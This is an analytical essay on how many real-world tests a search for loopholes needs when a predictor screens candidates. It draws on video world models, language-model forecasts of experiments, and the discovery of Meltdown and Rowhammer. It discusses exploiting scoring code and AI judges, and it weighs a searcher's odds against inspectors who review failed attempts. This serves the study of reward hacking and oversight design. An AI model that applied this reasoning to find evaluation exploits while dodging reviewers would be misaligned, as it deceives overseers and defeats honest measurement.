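To measure how often a model misses failures on a real robot, researchers have to find those failures without relying on the model's predictions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *World Models Dream of Success* with a robot arm that moved a cup. They altered the movements from recordings of successful attempts, for instance by opening the gripper too early or tilting the wrist. They ran the altered movements on the arm to see which ones failed, then had a video model generate the outcome from the same starting point. The model had been adapted to this scene by training on only successful demonstrations.

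For 65 of 71 real failures, the generated ending was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure may exaggerate the problem, because in a different set of 15 failures, 13 of the generated videos counted as successes by this measure, but only 8 did when people judged them. Even so, a model that shows a success for about half of real failures would be a poor tool for finding weaknesses.

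Xu and colleagues then trained the model on 90 of the real failures, together with some successes. They tested it on 30 failures from demonstrations kept out of this training, and it generated endings that looked like successes in 10 cases. A model given the same amount of extra training on successes alone made this mistake in 27. The original model apparently lacked examples of failure, which the researchers had to collect by making a real robot fail.

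Reducing misses can increase false alarms. In a similar experiment that used a conventional simulator as the reference, training on failures cut the share of failures that the model rated as successes from 80 to 30 percent, but raised the share of successes that it rated as failures from 31 to 38 percent. On another set of tasks, the model missed fewer than 3 percent of failures but also predicted failure for 99 percent of successes.

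A model that correctly predicts a policy's overall success rate may still be wrong about what makes it fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models with a conventional simulator. The model that best tracked the success rates of different policies had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator on that measure, but only 0.05 on the stage of a task at which each policy failed. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66 percent of the simulator's runs. In another video model, the figure was 6 percent, and most of the failures happened later, when the robot put a block down.

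Zhang and colleagues also looked for pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a small change in an object's position, angle or size made a policy much less reliable. They chose 60 pairs in which the policy's success rate in simulation differed by at least 30 percentage points, and tested all seven video models on them. The models understated the difference in 95 percent of the 420 comparisons. The choice of pairs partly explains this, since a model has little room to exaggerate a change that is already very large, but it doesn't explain why the models so often got the direction wrong. The best model for each kind of change identified the scene where the policy was less reliable in 69 percent of pairs for position, 59 percent for angle and 76 percent for size. When the researchers reran the simulator, it agreed with its earlier results in at least 95 percent of pairs.

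In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success from 100 percent to zero. Four of the video models predicted a rise, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 points. A searcher who relied on any of them would have had little reason to try that angle on a robot. Loopholes that depend on a threshold, such as the one for "new" screens in Pokémon Red, would be easy to miss in the same way, because a model that smooths out sudden changes would hide the point at which the exploit starts to work.

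## How many tests each kind of loophole needs

Misses and false alarms both make a search longer, but by very different amounts. Suppose a system allows 1,000 possible behaviours and exactly one is a working loophole. Finding it by trying them in random order takes about 500 tests on average. Now suppose a predictor screens all 1,000 first. It keeps the real loophole and wrongly keeps 1 percent of the other 999, which leaves about 11 candidates. Trying those the same way finds the loophole after about 6 tests on average.

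In general, if there are *N* behaviours and the predictor wrongly keeps a share *f* of the worthless ones, the average is

tests = 1 + *f*(*N* − 1)/2,

because about half of the false candidates come up before the real one. Without a predictor, *f* is 1 and the formula gives 500.5. Even a predictor that brought *f* down to zero would leave one test, to confirm the exploit. Here prediction cuts the search more than eighty-fold, in line with the weak claim.

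The number of tests depends heavily on the number of possible behaviours. With a million behaviours, the same predictor would leave about 10,000 false candidates, and the search would take about 5,000 tests. Real systems rarely come with a list of behaviours, and the number can be very large because a searcher can vary a long plan in many ways. To keep the search to a handful of tests, a predictor needs a lower false-alarm rate as the number of behaviours grows.

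### Misses, penalties and tuning

If the predictor rejects the real loophole, the searcher tests the 10 or so false candidates and then has to start on the 990 behaviours that the predictor rejected. That takes about 505 tests on average, slightly more than with no predictor. A predictor that makes this mistake one time in five needs 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 505, or about 106 tests on average, and nearly all of them come from the misses.

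Many searchers would give up long before the 505th test, and they usually don't know whether a loophole exists. Suppose a designer initially thinks a system is equally likely to have one loophole or none. If the designer tests every candidate on this predictor's shortlist and none works, the chance that there is a loophole is still one in six.

A failed test can also end the search. Suppose an inspector notices one failed attempt in ten and stops the search when that happens. A searcher with 11 candidates then has about a 62 percent chance of finding the loophole before being stopped, while a searcher with all 1,000 behaviours to try has about a 1 percent chance. If the first failure always ends the search, these chances fall to 9 percent and 0.1 percent. Prediction therefore helps a taxpayer with a doubtful scheme much more than a program that can keep retrying a video game, even if it removes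 the same number of tests for both.

Tuning reduces the saving. If the right behaviour needs 20 more attempts before it works reliably, the totals become 26 tests with the predictor and about 520 without it, and the saving drops from eighty-fold to twenty-fold. Thompson's tone circuit needed about 5,000 tests to recover perfect performance after it was moved to another part of the same chip. With that much tuning, the totals would be about 5,006 and 5,500, and the shortlist would save only 9 percent. A good model could also reduce the tuning, but only if it included whatever the tuning had to correct.

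### How well language models forecast experiments

Rajan's software patches give one direct measurement of a predictor of loopholes. For other subjects, the nearest evidence comes from studies in which language models forecast the results of ordinary experiments. Most of these ask which of two options did better, and a little arithmetic turns the answers into a number of tests. If a predictor puts a share *p* of pairs in the right order, then a share 1 − *p* of the other behaviours will, on average, rank above the loophole. Testing from the top of the ranking down takes

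tests = 1 + (1 − *p*)(*N* − 1).

For 1,000 behaviours, this gives about 500 tests at 50 percent accuracy, 361 at 64 percent and 231 at 77 percent. The predictor that needed only 6 tests was right on 99.5 percent of pairs. This conversion assumes that a loophole is as hard to tell from other behaviours as the options in these studies are from each other. A loophole far better than its rivals should be easier to pick out, as with the optimizer's curse, unless the way it works is new to the predictor.

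BrainBench, an early test of this kind, uses neuroscience papers. Each question gives two versions of a paper's abstract, one with the real finding and one with an altered one, and the model's choice is the version whose wording it predicts better. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that the models beat the experts and were right more often when they were confident. But in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well. This suggests that a model can score well by using statistical patterns in published findings, without working through an experiment as a scientist would. Such patterns may not help much with a loophole that nobody has written about.

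In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described two competing AI methods to a model and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time did about as well as guessing. GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for finding related papers, was right on 77 percent of 1,585 newer pairs. On a subset of 45 pairs about language processing, it got 29 right, while a majority vote of five specialists got 22. The sample is small, and taking only the best specialist on each topic raises the human score to 27.

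Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) also reached 77 percent in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, using a much smaller model trained on about 10,600 pairs. GPT-5 scored 61 percent without that training. In both studies the predictors' skill came largely from past results, so they spare the next researcher some tests by drawing on thousands that earlier researchers ran.

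A model can also seem to forecast a result it has already read. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) finds that models' accuracy was up to 0.26 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on questions from their training period. Without those questions, the lead of large commercial models over models that run on a local computer shrank from 35.8 to 8.9 percent. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), measured accuracy rose steadily with the known amount of leaked material in training. To prevent such leakage, Wen and colleagues used test pairs in which at least one method was newer than the model's training data, and blocked the search tool from returning later papers. Accuracy on unpublished ideas was 63.6 percent, which is probably a safer estimate of how well the model predicts new results.

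Leaks spoil the measurement of foresight, but they would help someone who simply wanted to find a loophole.

### Which results need an experiment

Forecasts in the natural sciences vary a great deal from one question to the next. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. With web search switched off, fifteen models, the newest from late 2025, got between 14 and 26 percent right, and human experts got about 20 percent. Many questions required a number or a written explanation, so guessing would have scored well below the 50 percent it earns on a choice between two options.

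The experts were much better than the models at knowing which of their own answers to trust. Both groups rated how far reasoning alone could settle each question. The experts were right about 80 percent of the time where they thought an experiment was least necessary, and about 5 percent of the time where they thought it was essential. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent whatever rating they gave. Someone with the experts' judgement could skip many tests, despite a poor overall record, by relying on predictions only where they think reasoning can settle the question.

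The models also did better on the questions that the experts rated as predictable, so some results seem easier for both people and models to predict.

In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave newer AI agents much more help: up to eight hours, a powerful processor and access to the web. The agents had to rank laboratory experiments by their measured results. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.478, though a safety filter blocked it from attempting more than half of the 100 public tasks. A typical run by any of the agents put 64 percent of pairs in the right order. The researchers avoided easy comparisons, such as results that simply rise with concentration, and chose tasks partly by how well GPT-6 Astra did on them in trials, so an ordinary sample of experiments might be easier to predict.

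Since the public tasks came from published papers, Tu and colleagues hid the measured results from the agents, removed names that would identify each study, and searched the records for signs that an agent had come across the source paper. They also added 16 tasks based on unpublished laboratory work. On these, 12 of the 13 agent set-ups did better than random ranking, so leaked answers can't explain all of the agents' success.

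In two of the unpublished tasks, agents ranked similar sets of battery liquids. Every set-up scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking them by how well they conduct electricity, but between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking them by the range of voltages they can withstand. Choosing a better agent would have made little difference to either result. Someone looking for a loophole in a battery test could probably have skipped the conductivity measurements, but would have needed the voltage ones.

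Longer reasoning did not help much in this study. GPT-6 Astra ran nearly five times as long at its highest effort setting as at medium but scored no higher. The agents' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), partly because many agents assumed that results would follow a single variable such as temperature. When several models give the same answer about a candidate, their agreement may therefore reflect only a shared assumption.

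### Saving tests with a mediocre predictor

A predictor that is right on little more than 60 percent of pairs can still be useful if testing a proposal takes far more resources than making one. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write data-analysis programs, each of which can take up to nine hours to run. A language model picked the better of two programs 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.8 percent for a rule that favoured the more complicated program. It picked the best of five 31 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

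The researchers then built an agent that proposed ten improvements, used the model to choose one, and ran only that one. On five tasks, it reached its best result in a sixth of the time a standard agent took, and its final results were about 6 percent better on average. *MLE-World* (2026) extends the idea with a model that predicts everything a program would print, including error messages, and whose confidence determines when a real run is needed.

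Zheng and colleagues also measured how reliable a run is. Agents normally score a program on data they set aside, but this score correctly predicted which program would do better in the final evaluation only 72.2 percent of the time. The count of 6 tests assumed that every test gives a definite answer. If a searcher tests on a copy of the evaluator that differs from the real one, the copy will accept some exploits that later fail and reject some that would have worked.

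A simple rule can sometimes replace a sophisticated predictor. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), the language model GPT-5.6 Sol chose early which of several AI training runs to keep. On average, the run it kept ended with a prediction error 0.027 higher than the best run's. Keeping whichever run was ahead at the time left a gap of 0.060, but a rule that excluded runs with one unpromising setting and otherwise kept the leader left a gap of only 0.015. Letting all the runs continue to the halfway point when the forecast showed a close race eliminated the early-leader method's gap, but this extra testing raised the computing time from 40 percent to 62.5 percent of the full amount.

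*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing time is saved by choosing experiments well. The model under test proposed experiments on eight problems in AI research, and the same second model always wrote and ran the code. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each problem (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An older model, Opus 5.0, became 1.38 times as efficient as before when it was made to think longer between experiments, though the interval for that gain includes no improvement.

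Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The same experiment gives slightly different results each time, which limits how accurately any predictor can forecast a single run. The researchers estimated this limit by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. The newest models closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of assuming that the last score would repeat and this limit.

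### Two hardware flaws and how researchers found them

Security research offers a useful comparison because people looking for flaws in computer hardware can both read manuals and test machines. The two flaws below resemble loopholes in a scoring rule, because a program can do only what the hardware permits and still defeat the protection the hardware is supposed to provide.

Meltdown and Spectre, announced in January 2018, are processor flaws that can expose private data. Meltdown affected nearly every Intel chip made since 1995 (*A CPU Researcher Explains Why It Took 22 Years to Discover*, 2018). Jann Horn, a security researcher at Google, found both flaws after he started reading Intel's manuals, which run to thousands of pages, in late April 2017 to check that the hardware could handle some demanding code (Davies, 2018, *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History*).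 The manuals explained what a chip does with work it has begun on a wrong guess, and Horn realised that this might leak secrets. He talked to a colleague about related research, tried some ideas on a borrowed computer, and reported the flaws to the chipmakers on 1 June, about five weeks after opening the manuals.

So Horn reached the central idea largely by reading, and used the computer to check it. But Horn also knew of earlier experiments on what small differences in timing can reveal, including work by a team at Graz University of Technology. Fogh (2018), in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, argues that years of research by many groups had made the flaw ready to be discovered. This would explain why several teams found it at nearly the same time. Gruber (2018) quotes a report that the Graz team was the fourth to tell Intel about this class of flaw within a few months.

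Chipmakers had the manuals, the designs and the chips for more than two decades before Spectre was found, which is evidence against the idea that readers will find whatever the documents imply. Paul Kocher, who helped to find Spectre, told the Taipei Times (2018) that processor designers had been looking at performance and not at security. More speed tests wouldn't have helped them, because they weren't asking whether the chips were secure.

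Rowhammer is a fault in computer memory in which repeatedly reading one location can corrupt data stored nearby. *RowHammer* (2016) reports tests on 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014, 110 of which had the fault. The earliest affected module dated from 2010, and every tested module from 2012 and 2013 was affected. According to *The RowHammer Problem* (2017), the researchers used test equipment they had first built to study how long memory chips retain data. Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, calls their original 2014 paper the first detailed scientific account of the fault, though others may have noticed it earlier.

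Mutlu and Kim's *RowHammer* attributes the errors to electrical interference that arose between neighbouring memory cells as manufacturers made them smaller. An engineer could have guessed that crowding the cells together would eventually cause such errors. But the engineer couldn't have worked out from general physics in which year they would start to matter or which modules would have them, so the researchers needed measurements. A confident prediction about a module from 2009 would probably have been wrong.

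Horn's reasoning applied to whole families of chips because they shared a feature described in the manuals. The memory researchers had to test many modules because the fault varied from one to another. But Mutlu and Kim report that the errors within a given module recur in predictable places, so a careful measurement of that module remains useful.

### Sorting loopholes by what has to be tested

The table sorts loopholes by what a searcher has to know, where to find that knowledge, and whether proposing, confirming or tuning a loophole requires a test.

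| Kind of loophole | What the searcher must know | Where to find it | Test to propose? | Test to confirm? | Test to tune? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable scoring code | What the code checks and how it interacts with other programs | Source files | No | Usually a few software runs | Seldom, except where timing matters |
| Published rules | A second meaning, and whether officials will accept it | Rules and past decisions, though much is unwritten | No | Yes, and failure may be costly | Seldom |
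| Documented measurement procedures | The procedure, and how the product behaves during it and outside it | Regulations, manuals and the maker's own records | No | Yes, often in private | Usually |
| Human and AI judges | What this judge can see and what persuades it | Partly in earlier studies | Often not | Yes | Yes, because success rates vary |
| Generic physical effects | The law involved and how strong the effect is here | Textbooks for the law, measurements for the strength | Often not | Yes | Usually |
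| Quirks of one device or place | The particular parts and surroundings | Almost nowhere until someone measures them | Usually | Yes | Yes, and again after a move |

A loophole often depends on several kinds of knowledge, and the kind that is hardest to look up determines how much testing the loophole needs. The NetHack trick belongs with readable code because a reader could have looked up nearly all of it. The circuit that became a radio used a well-known physical effect, but it belongs in the last row because it also depended on the computers in one laboratory.

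By Rajan's figures, finding a working exploit in readable code takes about seven software runs. For published tax rules, an expert had to read about three of o1-preview's schemes to find each promising one, though a taxpayer may get only one attempt at the real test. When the measurement procedure is documented, as in the Volkswagen case, keeping the tests private matters much more than how many there are.

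With an AI judge, one query can show that a phrase sometimes works, but learning how often takes many more. If a judge accepts a phrase about 10 percent of the time, a searcher needs nearly 400 queries to measure that rate to within 3 percentage points. Thompson's original search is at the high end, with 250,000 tests. A better method would surely have needed fewer, but it would still have needed some, because no document could have supplied the properties of one particular patch of silicon.

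### What makes a loophole easier or harder to predict

New documentation can let people answer a question by reading that previously required a physical test. After the Rowhammer measurements were published, a reader could have predicted that a module made in 2013 would very likely have the fault, without testing it. The documentation has to cover the right subject. Zheng and colleagues found that a model given only two programs picked the better one 56.7 percent of the time. Adding a written report on the data raised this to 61.3 percent, while with an irrelevant report it was 56.8 percent.

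Hiding a specification may push searchers towards testing, but it also makes honest work harder. On four of their problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule and the practice scores from two models. This cut the models' efficiency to about half or less, though four problems are too few for a reliable estimate. Both models built their own versions of the evaluation, and the older model's versions often predicted the real scores poorly.

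Sensors can replace some trials with passive observation, as an aerial near Layzell's bench might have done. But someone needs a reason to switch them on. The memory researchers were lucky to already have equipment that suited their problem, since they had built it for something else.

A change in the system can raise or lower the number of tests a loophole needs. Smaller memory cells made an old physical effect newly important, so earlier tests of older modules gave false reassurance about newer ones. Successive speed improvements in processors widened the timing differences between kinds of memory access until they stood out clearly from the background noise (Hackaday, 2018). Replacing an AI judge with a new version can immediately make measured success rates out of date. If a manufacturer makes its devices more uniform, a finding from one unit can apply to the rest.

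Designers can also make a loophole riskier to test without making it harder to predict. If a coding environment records failed attempts and a person reviews them, a searcher who once tested a hundred candidates may be able to risk only two or three. The searcher then has to rely more on prediction to choose which candidates to test, and one who predicts poorly will probably be caught before finding anything.
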